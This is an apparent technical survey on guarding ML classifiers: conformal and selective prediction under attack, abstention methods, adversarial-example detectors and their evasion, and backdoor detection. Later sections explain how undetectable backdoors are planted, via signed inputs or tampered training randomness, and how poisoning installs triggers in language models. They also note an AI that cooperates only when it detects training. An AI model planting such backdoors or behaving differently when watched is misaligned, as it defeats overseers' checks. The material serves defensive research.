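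An attacker who chooses the input breaks the exchangeability assumption, even without altering the image. Suppose someone takes a hundred photographs of stop signs and sends only the one whose true label has the lowest p-value. Each photograph may be ordinary, but the one sent is not a random draw. If the photographs are independent, its p-value will be 0.05 or less roughly 99% of the time. An attacker who wants a wrong answer released doesn't need to break the assumption, because the guarantee doesn't limit the p-values of wrong labels.

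### Conformal prediction for altered inputs

Researchers have extended the guarantee to ordinary inputs that an attacker has altered by a limited amount. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) gives the usual definition, which goes back to work by Gendler and colleagues. The prediction set must contain the true label with probability at least 1 − e, however the attacker alters the input within a fixed distance of the original.

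Suppose the ordinary method keeps every label with a nonconformity score of 6 or less, and someone has proved that no permitted alteration of the input can raise a score by more than 2. The robust method then keeps every label with a score of 8 or less. A true label that scored at most 6 before the alteration scores at most 8 after it, so the robust set for the altered input contains the true label whenever the ordinary set for the original input did. The higher threshold also admits more wrong labels, so the sets are larger and less useful.

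It is difficult to prove how far a score can move when the input is altered. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that use either randomized smoothing, which averages a model's output over noisy copies of the input, or formal verification of the network. Lipschitz-bounded networks limit the movement by construction, much like the network in Sitawarin and Wagner's certified defence. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) ensures only that prediction sets contain the true label often enough on average, whereas earlier methods ensure that every set containing the true label still contains it after the alteration.

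In *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, Qian and Xing (2025) applied an attack to the calibration examples. They found that the share of prediction sets containing the true label changes in only one direction as this attack gets stronger, so an operator can adjust the share by changing the attack's strength. A single strength can keep the share close to its target over a range of attacks at prediction time. Training the network on adversarial examples also made the sets smaller. This method is weaker than a proved bound on the score, because the operator has to choose a calibration attack that resembles the real one.

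All of these methods assume that the attacker starts from an ordinary input and changes it only slightly. Their guarantees don't cover someone who uploads a completely unrelated picture.

### Selective prediction

A system can also abstain without p-values by using selective prediction, which pairs a classifier h with a scoring function g and a threshold τ. The system returns h(x) if g(x) is at least τ, and otherwise abstains. The most common score is the network's highest class probability. Selective prediction goes back to Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

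Operators judge such a system by its coverage, the share of inputs on which it gives an answer, and by its error rate on the inputs it accepts. (Papers on conformal prediction use "coverage" for something else, namely how often the prediction set contains the true label.)

Suppose a classifier labels ten pictures and gives its labels scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.76, 0.69, 0.58 and 0.41, and the labels that scored 0.88 and 0.41 are wrong.

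| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers released | Error on accepted inputs | Correct answers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 1 | 17% | 3 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 0 | 0% | 4 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 makes the system refuse three more correct answers. It also raises the error rate, because the mistake made with confidence 0.88 is now one of only six answers. A stricter threshold helps only if the answers it removes are more likely to be wrong than the ones it keeps.

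A perfect score would put both wrong answers at the bottom, and the system could then answer eight of the ten pictures without an error. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use this ideal as a benchmark. If the classifier's accuracy on all inputs is a, the best possible accuracy at coverage c is:

1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a

The example reaches the best possible value at 90% coverage (0.8/0.9, or 89%). At 60% coverage it reaches 83%, against a possible 100%.

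### Why real systems fall short of the best curve

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap between the real and the ideal accuracy at any coverage is at most the sum of five terms. The first comes from ambiguous inputs that no classifier could label reliably. The second covers any limits on the model that keep it from learning the right rule, and the third covers any cases where the score ranks wrong answers above correct ones. The fourth comes from setting the threshold and measuring accuracy on a finite sample, and it shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The fifth covers imperfect training and any difference between the training data and the inputs the system later receives.

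People often try to improve selective prediction by adjusting a model's confidence so that, for example, 80% of the answers with confidence 0.8 are right. Such an adjustment usually preserves the order of the scores, so it doesn't change which inputs the system accepts at a given coverage or how accurate it is on them. In the ten-picture example, the mistake at 0.88 would still rank above four correct answers, whatever its new score.

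Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100 with three networks of different sizes. Temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw class scores by a constant, made the confidences more accurate but left the gap about as large as before. It can reorder inputs slightly, because each probability depends on the scores of all the classes. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, probably because the networks tend to disagree on hard inputs, which lowers their average confidence. But five networks make a complex check, and nobody can inspect them as they could a short program.

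Rabanser's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), proposes a source of disagreement that takes less computation: the copies of a network that developers often save at intervals during training. If the answer for an input keeps changing from copy to copy, the final network is more likely to be wrong about it. The method requires no change to the network or its training and can work with any model whose developers kept the copies. Rabanser reports that it matched the best existing methods and held up better than many of them under training with differential privacy. The thesis also finds that a provider can manipulate uncertainty scores to refuse chosen users.

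To test whether a score can be improved, Rabanser and Papernot also suggest training a second model to predict which of the first model's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the first model's own confidence does, the ranking contains avoidable errors. If it doesn't, better scores are unlikely to help much, and the operator has more reason to look for better data or a stronger model.

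These findings mostly concern inputs similar to the training data. The gap widened as corruption of CIFAR-10 images got worse, and also when a cancer-detection model was given images from a different hospital system. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many selective-prediction scores come from methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and gives the example of a model trained on photographs of cats and then given paintings of them. The model may still predict the right label, but its old threshold no longer corresponds to the same error rate.

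### Abstaining on inputs of any kind

An attacker can do much more damage than a change of hospital. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, trained SelectiveNet, a network designed to abstain, on eight lower-case handwritten letters. To build a hostile test set, they took one image per letter that a classifier had got wrong, made 3,000 copies of each, changing a single pixel very slightly in each copy, and mixed the copies with ordinary letters. SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.78% on the hostile set. A check that examines each image on its own can't detect the repetition, so an attacker who finds one accepted error can repeat it.

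Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the learner, the algorithm that produces the classifier and the check, examine a batch of test inputs before deciding which ones to answer. The process has three steps:

1. The learner receives n labelled examples from an ordinary source P and trains a classifier h.
2. The attacker, who knows h and the learner's code, takes n fresh inputs from P and replaces any number of them with anything at all.
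3. The learner receives the resulting batch without labels and chooses which inputs to answer.

The method bounds the share of the batch that the system answers wrongly and the share of the original, unmodified inputs that it would reject. It can't bound the share of the batch that it rejects, because the attacker may have replaced every input, in which case rejecting them all may be the only safe choice.

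The Rejectron algorithm searches the allowed class of classifiers for one that agrees with the trained classifier h on all the training examples but disagrees with h on many inputs in the test batch. It rejects the inputs on which the two disagree, then searches again. It stops when no such classifier disagrees with h on remaining inputs that make up more than a share ε of the batch.

Goldwasser and colleagues assume in their proof that the correct labelling rule is in the class. If the accepted inputs that h mislabels made up more than a share ε of the batch, the search would not have stopped, because the correct rule would agree with h on the training data and disagree with it on those inputs. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it is unlikely to reject many new inputs from the same source.

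How small ε can be depends on the class's VC dimension d, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3. With probability at least 1 − δ, both rates are at most:

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For d = 10 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 17% with 10,000 examples and about 2% with a million. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable for some classes, so halving the bound takes roughly four times as much data, whereas in ordinary learning about twice as much is enough. The VC dimension of a large neural network is usually so high that the formula gives no guarantee.

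The guarantee also depends on the assumption that the class contains the correct rule. If the best rule in the class is wrong on up to 2% of both ordinary and test inputs, no method can guarantee that the error rate and the rejection rate are both below 5%. This kind of protection is therefore weakest on tasks where machine learning makes frequent mistakes.

Rejectron needs a procedure that finds, for any set of labelled examples, the classifier in a given class that makes the fewest errors. For many simple classes, no fast procedure is known. In the letter experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues used a rough substitute. They trained a model to tell training images from test images and rejected the images that clearly belonged to the test set. This method had low error and rejected few ordinary letters.

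The need for a batch is a practical obstacle to running the check at prediction time. A car can't wait for a few thousand more pictures before it reacts to a sign. A website that blocks offensive images could run the check once a day and remove images afterwards, which is one of the uses Goldwasser and colleagues suggest. They also warn against using the method to make up for unrepresentative training data. A face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces might refuse to answer for dark-skinned people, so collecting better data would be preferable.

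### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

In *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) looked for guarantees that can be computed quickly. Their learner receives labelled training data and an unlabelled sample of the test data, as in Goldwasser's setting, but accepts or rejects the test set as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier's error rate on the test data must be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

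One of their methods computes the average of each input feature over the test sample, then the average of each product of two features, and so on up to products of k features. If any average is far from its expected value for ordinary inputs, the method rejects the sample. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign as the label. When the averages match, a polynomial that is close to the correct rule on the training inputs is also close to it on the test inputs.

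The arithmetic is easy to inspect, but there can be a lot of it. For a 784-pixel image, products of up to four pixels require about 16 billion averages.

The method is efficient for several classical types of rule, including halfspaces (which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold), intersections of a few halfspaces, and small decision trees. It makes no assumption about the test inputs, but the training inputs must follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, which real photographs don't. Even under such a distribution, no learner of this kind is efficient for some classes. For monotone functions of d bits, whose output can never switch from 1 to 0 when an input bit switches from 0 to 1, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in d, although ordinary learning takes time exponential only in about √d.

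The acceptance requirement applies only when the two distributions are identical. After a hospital installs a new scanner, the learner could reject every batch, even if the classifier would have been right on all of them.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends efficient algorithms of this kind to neural networks with a fixed number of layers, again under assumptions about the training inputs. These networks are still simpler than the ones in commercial use.

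*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without assumptions about the training distribution, deciding whether to accept or reject whole batches is no easier than deciding for single inputs. A learner that rejects a batch has told it apart from the training data, so single inputs must carry at least a little information about which source they came from. The proof amplifies this information by dividing the possible inputs into regions and running the learner again in each one. The resulting system rejects inputs from regions where test inputs are common and training inputs are rare.

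Deciding efficiently about single inputs was already known to be as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory, even for halfspaces. Because of this equivalence, the same is true for whole batches. Klivans and colleagues avoided this difficulty for halfspaces by letting the learner, before receiving the test data, request labels for inputs it chooses.

Under assumptions about the training inputs, algorithms can now decide much faster whether to accept a single input. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) first trains a classifier. It then looks for a polynomial whose average, over the inputs that the classifier gives a particular label, is much higher in the test data than in the training data. It rejects the inputs on which the polynomial is largest and repeats the search. Each round removes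 a larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs, so the algorithm rejects few ordinary inputs. The table compares running times, where d is the number of features and the permitted error and rejection rates are constant.

| Type of rule | Training inputs | Best earlier method | Chandrasekaran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on a quadratic polynomial | Uniformly random bits | 2^O(d) | Polynomial in d |
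| Combination of a fixed number of halfspaces | Log-concave (a family that includes Gaussians) | None | Polynomial in d |
| "Or" of s conditions, each an "and" of bits | Uniformly random bits | About d^√s | d^O(log² s) |

Their error bound also gets looser as the operator tolerates fewer false rejections. Suppose one rule in the class is the best on both training and test data, and it is wrong on 1% of the training inputs and none of the test inputs. If the operator tolerates a false rejection rate of 10%, the bound on wrong answers is about 20%. If the operator tolerates 40%, the bound is about 5%.

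*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) identifies a weakness in the whole-batch guarantee when no rule in the class is perfect. If the best rule is wrong on 5% of inputs, the standard definition lets the learner accept with an error of about 15%, even when the test data are no different from the training data. The paper proposes a stricter condition that compares the classifier with every rule in the class. Existing algorithms can still meet this condition, but the known hardness results for ordinary learning with noisy labels also apply to it.

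### Inputs that arrive one at a time

Most deployed systems must answer each input before the next one arrives. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel et al., 2023) introduced a model of this situation. In each round, the input is either a fresh draw from an ordinary source or one chosen by an attacker, and the learner isn't told which. The learner gives a label or abstains, then receives the correct label. Every wrong label counts as a mistake, but an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary, because abstaining is the right response to an attacker's input.

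Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give nearly the best possible guarantees for this model. Their learner tracks every rule that fits the labels so far. For each new input, it groups these rules by the label they give and measures how much uncertainty would remain in each group. If both groups are still large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label of the larger group. Each wrong prediction shrinks the remaining uncertainty by at least a constant factor, so the number of mistakes is limited whatever the attacker does.

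If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, then over T rounds, for any β > 0 that the operator chooses:

mistakes ≤ d · log(1 + β) / log(4/3)

expected abstentions on ordinary inputs ≤ 2T/β

With d = 10 and a million rounds, setting β to a million allows at most 480 mistakes and two expected abstentions on ordinary inputs. Lowering β to 10,000 reduces the limit on mistakes to 320 but raises the limit on expected abstentions to 200. These limits hold even against an attacker who can send any input and adapt to the learner's earlier answers.

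These guarantees depend on the learner knowing the ordinary distribution, which it rarely does for photographs or text. When the learner doesn't know the distribution and the attacker has to fix the hostile inputs in advance, Blanchard and colleagues show that the best balance is on the order of √(dT) mistakes and √(dT) abstentions on ordinary inputs, or about 3,200 of each in the same example, up to a constant factor. They also construct cases in which no learner can do better. The known bounds are worse when the attacker can adapt, though only modestly for classes such as halfspaces.

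The learner also needs to receive the correct label. In the motivating example, a processor guesses which branch a program will take so that it can begin work early, and it always finds out soon afterwards whether the guess was right. Blanchard and colleagues give nearly the same guarantees for the harder case in which the learner gets the label only after making a prediction. However, a car that has misread a sign may never receive the correct label. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to imitation learning, in which a system copies an expert's actions. The system can stop if its surroundings begin to respond differently from those in its training data.

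## Detecting manipulated inputs

The checks so far measure how well a prediction fits earlier data, whatever the reason for a poor fit. A detector of manipulated inputs looks only for signs that somebody has altered an input on purpose or that the input contains a backdoor trigger, and rejects the input if it finds them.

Detecting a manipulated input seems easier than classifying it correctly. If someone puts stickers on a stop sign, a robust classifier still has to return "stop", while a detector only has to recognize that something is wrong and can reject the picture without identifying the sign. Researchers also assumed that adversarial examples differ measurably from natural images, so that a fairly simple statistical test on a network's internal values could detect them.

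Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, evaded all ten proposed detectors they examined, using attacks designed for each one. They changed the objective that an ordinary attack optimises, so that doing well on it required fooling the detector as well as the model. The most obvious choice of objective often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

A detector's error rates mean little for security until it has been tested against an adaptive attacker. A reported 95% detection rate applies only to the adversarial images tested, which were all made in one way. The same limitation applies to DkNN's low credibility scores on attacks that were not designed to fool its neighbour search. Even an adaptive test can mislead, since an attack may fail only because it was poorly designed. It would help to have a way to judge a detector's claims without first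 inventing the attack that breaks it.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022) provides such a test in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. He proves that any robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier for alterations half as large, although that classifier is too slow to be practical.

In this setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust at distance r on an ordinary input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version of x within distance r, either returns the right label or rejects. Requiring the correct label for x rules out a detector that rejects everything. A classifier that cannot reject must label x and all of these altered versions correctly to be robust at distance r on x.

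Suppose a detector fails to be robust at distance r on a share β of ordinary inputs. Tramèr builds a classifier from it that works as follows on an input x̂, which an attacker may have altered:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all the points within distance r/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that point's label.
3. If there is no such point, return a random label.

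This classifier fails to be robust at distance r/2 on at most a share β of ordinary inputs. Suppose the detector is robust at distance r on an input x, and an attacker moves x by at most r/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within r of x. If it rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted point, because x itself is within r/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Any point the search finds is at most r/2 from x̂, and therefore at most r from x, so its label is right. The classifier can therefore fail only on inputs where the detector fails. It is also at least as accurate as the detector on unaltered inputs, because it copies every label that the detector gives them.

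A number line illustrates the factor of two. Suppose ordinary inputs of classes A and B are at 0 and 5, and the detector is robust at distance 4 on both. The detector must reject every point from 1 to 4, because each is within 4 of both inputs and either label would be wrong for one of them. If an attacker moves the first input from 0 to 2, the detector rejects it and the classifier searches from 0 to 4. In that range, the detector can accept only points between 0 and 1, and any it accepts there are labeled A, so the classifier returns A. If the attacker had moved the input to 2.5, the search would have covered 0.5 to 4.5 and might have returned B.

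Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes", the receiver can notice up to two flipped digits but correct only one.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can change by up to 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, there are up to 9^3,072 images to check, a number with more than 2,900 digits. Attackers use gradients to search such regions quickly, but a gradient search can miss an accepted point, and the proof requires a search that always finds one if it exists.

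### Why a slow classifier still matters

The slow classifier needs no training data beyond what the detector used, since it only calls the finished detector many times. Tramèr thinks that data, rather than computing power, currently limits robust classifiers. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples already produces networks that resist attack on all of their training images, but it is hard to make this resistance carry over to new images. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an artificial task, greater robustness requires more data however much computation is available.

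Under this view, a claim about a detector should be as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier. Tramèr imagines a classifier that is right on 90% of CIFAR-10 images even when each pixel value is altered by up to 4/255. The best comparable classifier at the time reached about 79%, so reviewers would be suspicious. They might more readily accept a claim of 90% for a detector at 8/255, yet the reduction turns that detector into the classifier they would doubt.

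The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that unlimited computation doesn't help, and Tramèr says he doesn't know whether it could. Other researchers have constructed tasks where a robust classifier exists but no fast one exists, though he considers those tasks unnatural. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, so some efficient process must be able to do it for natural images. His classifier also uses its extra computation only at prediction time, which presumably helps less than unlimited computation during training would.

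### Auditing 14 detectors

Tramèr applied the reduction to 14 published detectors, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For each detector, he compared the accuracy claimed at some distance r with the accuracy of the best classifiers he knew of at r/2. Where a paper gave only error rates, he subtracted the rates of false rejections, missed attacks and ordinary mistakes from 100%. This can count the same image twice, so the accuracy actually claimed may be higher.

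For example, the detector of Raghuram and colleagues tests the labels of neighbours at each layer. On CIFAR-10, it made ordinary mistakes on 5% of images, missed up to 19% of attacks and rejected up to 20% of legitimate images. Subtracting these from 100% leaves at least 56%. The table includes this result and detectors by Miller and colleagues, Hendrycks and Gimpel, Roth and colleagues, and Jha and colleagues. "Total" distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and "per pixel" distance is the largest change to any single value.

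| Detector | Images | Distance r | Claimed accuracy with rejection at r | Best classifier at r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST | 8.9 total | at least 74% | 0% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 total | at least 56% | 10% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 total | at least 75% | 30% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |
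| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 per pixel | at least 30% | 55% |

All of the 14 detectors except those of Roth and Jha implied a classifier more robust than any Tramèr knew of, in most cases by a wide margin. The MNIST claim in the first row can't hold for all attacks. A distance of 8.9 is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker can replace one image with the other.

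Most of the 14 papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks. Some tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak, which is how Tramèr explains Raghuram's figures. A detector that beats the best known classifier may still work, since its inventors could have made a breakthrough in robust classification without realizing it. But many of the detectors were simple tests on a network's features, and simple approaches to robust classification have a poor record. Other researchers later used stronger attacks to break detectors from several of the papers.

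Certified defences are a useful comparison because their accuracy figures hold against every attack of the stated size. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier that Tramèr considered was right on 39% of images when attacks could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The best certified detector reached 37% with changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the figures were 33% and 32%. Detection tolerated changes twice as large with similar accuracy, as the theory predicts, but offered almost no further advantage.

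### What the reduction leaves open

Detectors are still possible despite the reduction. At the time of the audit, a detector that classified an input correctly or rejected it 79% of the time at 8/255 would have been plausible, and it could have run quickly even though the matching classifier could not. Fast detectors may exist for tasks where robust classification is possible but computationally hard. The theorem also concerns the worst alteration within a given distance, so a detector can be good at catching attackers who use standard tools and don't know about the check.

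The proof needs a distance measure under which two changes of size r/2 never move the input further than r. Tramèr points out that the usual measure for adversarial patches, the number of adjacent pixels they cover, doesn't have this property, so the theorem doesn't cover attacks such as stickers on a stop sign.

Tramèr also proves the converse. A classifier that is not robust at distance r/2 on a share β of inputs can be turned into a detector that fails at distance r on at most the same share. The detector searches the points within r/2 of its input and rejects the input if the classifier labels any of them differently. If it wrongly accepted an input x̂ at distance r from the original x, every point within r/2 of x̂ would have the wrong label, including the point halfway between x̂ and x. But that point is also within r/2 of x, where a robust classifier is right. Tramèr states this for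 any measure of distance, but the argument requires a halfway point, which exists for images under the usual measures.

Converting a detector into a classifier preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs from legitimate users, but the reverse conversion reduces it to the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the resulting detector rejects every ordinary input that is too close to a boundary between labels.

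A certified classifier can quickly approximate this detector by rejecting every input it cannot certify. Sitawarin and Wagner's nearest-neighbour system, for example, could certify 36% of MNIST digits against alterations smaller than 1. If it withheld its uncertified answers, it would respond to only about a third of ordinary digits. But for the digits it answered correctly, no alteration smaller than 2 could make it give a wrong answer.

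### Spotting a backdoor trigger

Unlike an adversarial example, a backdoor trigger doesn't need to be a small alteration of another input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study whether a defender can recognise a trigger at the moment it arrives. They define the problem as a game about functions that return 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from an agreed class.
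2. A random draw from the source selects the trigger x*.
3. The attacker replaces f with a function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on x*, and may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender can study the function in full and must accept or reject.

The defender wins by accepting the clean pair or rejecting the tampered one, so guessing wins half the time.

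The random trigger makes the defender's task much easier, since a real attacker would choose the trigger. Christiano and colleagues argue that without it the attacker wins too easily. For example, if every function in the class returns 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who chose f after seeing x* could let f return 1 only on x*, and let f* return 1 only on some other random input. Whether or not the function had been tampered with, the defender would almost always see a function that returns 1 on one random input, together with a different input on which it returns 0, and so could not detect the tampering.

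The defender can't trust the function on the suspicious input but does know that it agrees with the original almost everywhere. The voting defence uses this:

1. Draw a sample of random inputs and label them with the function received.
2. Train a new function on this sample, and use it to predict the label of the suspicious input.
3. Repeat with fresh samples and take a majority vote.
4. Reject if the majority disagrees with the function received.

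If the sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, the chance that it contains any input on which f and f* differ is at most about one in five, so most of the newly trained functions learn only the original behaviour. The sample must also be large enough to learn from, and the size needed grows with the VC dimension d of the class. Christiano and colleagues prove that the chance of losing is at most about 15dε, plus a small amount for an unlucky vote. For d = 10, the 15dε term is 0.015% if the backdoor changes one answer in a million and 15% if it changes one in a thousand.

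They also prove that no defender can beat this by more than a constant factor. So with unlimited computing time, a class is defendable with near certainty only if ε is far below 1/d. This method most easily catches backdoors that change very few answers, because they make the function unlike anything a learner would produce from ordinary samples.

The voting defence is a poor candidate for a simple check because the proof requires more than 900 rounds of training for each suspicious input to bring the risk of an unlucky vote below 1%. The learning method that gives the best bound also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that any efficient learning method can replace it, provided the backdoor changes few enough answers. If a polynomial-time algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, to any desired accuracy, then a polynomial-time defender can detect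 triggers for functions in that class.

### When checking is easier than learning

The reverse doesn't hold, since some classes are defendable but not efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues prove this with a contrived class of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. An attacker can't insert a backdoor because no two functions in the class are nearly identical.

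Decision trees are a more natural case with a simple defence. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows branches until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When the source produces uniformly random bits, the defender only has to count the bits the tree tested and reject the input if there were too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the answer on one input in 2^40, or about a trillion. A random input reaches a given leaf at depth 20 with probability 1/2^20, so it reaches some leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most about 0.1%. The trigger reaches one leaf in the original tree and one in the tampered tree, and every input that reaches both leaves gets different answers from the two trees. If the depths of these leaves added up to less than 40, more than one input in 2^40 would reach both, which exceeds the attacker's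 limit. At least one of the leaves must therefore have a depth of 20 or more. It is almost certainly the one in the tampered tree, because the trigger was a random input to the original. Rejecting inputs that reach depth 20 catches the trigger about 99.9% of the time and takes no longer than running the tree.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses how the function computes its answers rather than the answers themselves. Other classes of function may need more ingenuity. For formulas built from "and" and "or", one might look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor that this check misses, because as he wrote it, every gate receives each combination at least an eighth of the time on random inputs. The check would reveal the backdoor only after someone rewrote the formula.

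For more powerful classes, there may be no efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which can carry out any computation that fits in a reasonable number of logic gates. They show that no polynomial-time defender does noticeably better than guessing in the game for this class. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), and that a circuit can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently distinguish two scrambled circuits with the same behaviour.

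The attacker starts with a circuit whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. To insert the backdoor, they use a version of the key that works everywhere except on the trigger, write the opposite answer for the trigger directly into the circuit, and scramble the result. The scrambling hides that one input is treated differently, and the modified key doesn't reveal the original answer. The attacker has changed only one answer, so a defender with unlimited computing time could still use the voting defence.

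Neural networks can imitate circuits, so an attacker could presumably hide a backdoor in a large network this way. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, although a trained network might be hard to read for other reasons. They are interested in backdoors as an analogy for a problem in AI alignment, a model that cooperates only when it detects signs of training. The analogy is imperfect because in the alignment case nobody has to make the bad behaviour work for a randomly chosen input. They also doubt that retraining would help, since a similar training process would have produced the problem.

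### Backdoors that inspection can't find

Christiano and colleagues let the defender see a suspicious input because of an earlier result about defenders who have only the model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it. The bank can test the classifier on past applications and will find it as accurate as promised.

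Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove three versions of this result, each under a different assumption.

| Model | What the inspector has | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | The ability to query it | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Networks trained with random Fourier features | The full model and its training data | Certain lattice problems are hard |
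| Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units | The full model and its training data | Finding a hidden cluster in a random network (planted clique) is hard |

In the first construction, the company adds a check to the classifier for a valid digital signature inside the input. Only the holder of the key can produce one, so an inspector who queries the classifier can't find an input on which it differs from the original. Someone who sees a few signed inputs can't make new ones either. This guarantee doesn't extend to an inspector who reads the model's internals.

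Even that doesn't expose the backdoors in the other two constructions. In both, the company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses at the start. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered numbers from random ones. The networks in these constructions are much simpler than commercial ones, and the theorems don't show that backdoors this hard to detect exist for today's large models.

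Undetectable backdoors also limit what certificates can achieve. Suppose a training method always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker plants an undetectable backdoor of the stronger type in one of them. Every input to the tampered classifier then has an adversarial example close by, so no sound procedure can certify any of its answers as stable at that distance. If an efficient, sound procedure could certify the original classifier's answers, it would distinguish the two classifiers, which contradicts undetectability. So any such procedure must fail on the original classifier too, even though that classifier is robust.

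Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider ways to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The customer could demand proof that the company ran the training algorithm correctly, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used, and it wouldn't help a customer who relies on the company's expertise to choose the algorithm. Further training by the customer doesn't necessarily remove the backdoor, since the signature version can survive it. Averaging the classifier's answers over noisy copies of an input can work, but only if the customer knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can plan larger alterations.

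In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2025) try to remove backdoors without detecting them. According to Christiano and colleagues, the defender only queries the suspect model and produces a label for the given input that is accurate on average. Goldwasser and colleagues have efficient methods for functions that are nearly linear or nearly polynomial, which are much simpler than those needed for image recognition.

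### Triggers installed through poisoned data

Many attackers can slip examples into a model's training data but can't rewrite the model or control its random numbers. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that this restriction weakens them considerably. Kaneko studies the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, which might be the presence of a particular word or something broader, like a writing style. Because an attacker can write new triggers after a defender blocks the old ones, Kaneko asks whether the defender can reconstruct the rule itself.

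One argument is that if a rule reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training process. A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the attacker to install. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it must either appear in the input, where the defender can read it, or reach the model through the labels.

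Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, trained to reply to triggers with a fixed phrase. One experiment used two rules of the same form, each with a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together as the number of examples grew. When the key was completely random, recovering the rule meant solving a problem that cryptographers believe is hard, and both stayed at chance. For rules of varying complexity, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker had used. Triggers based on sentence structure, style or word statistics followed the same pattern.

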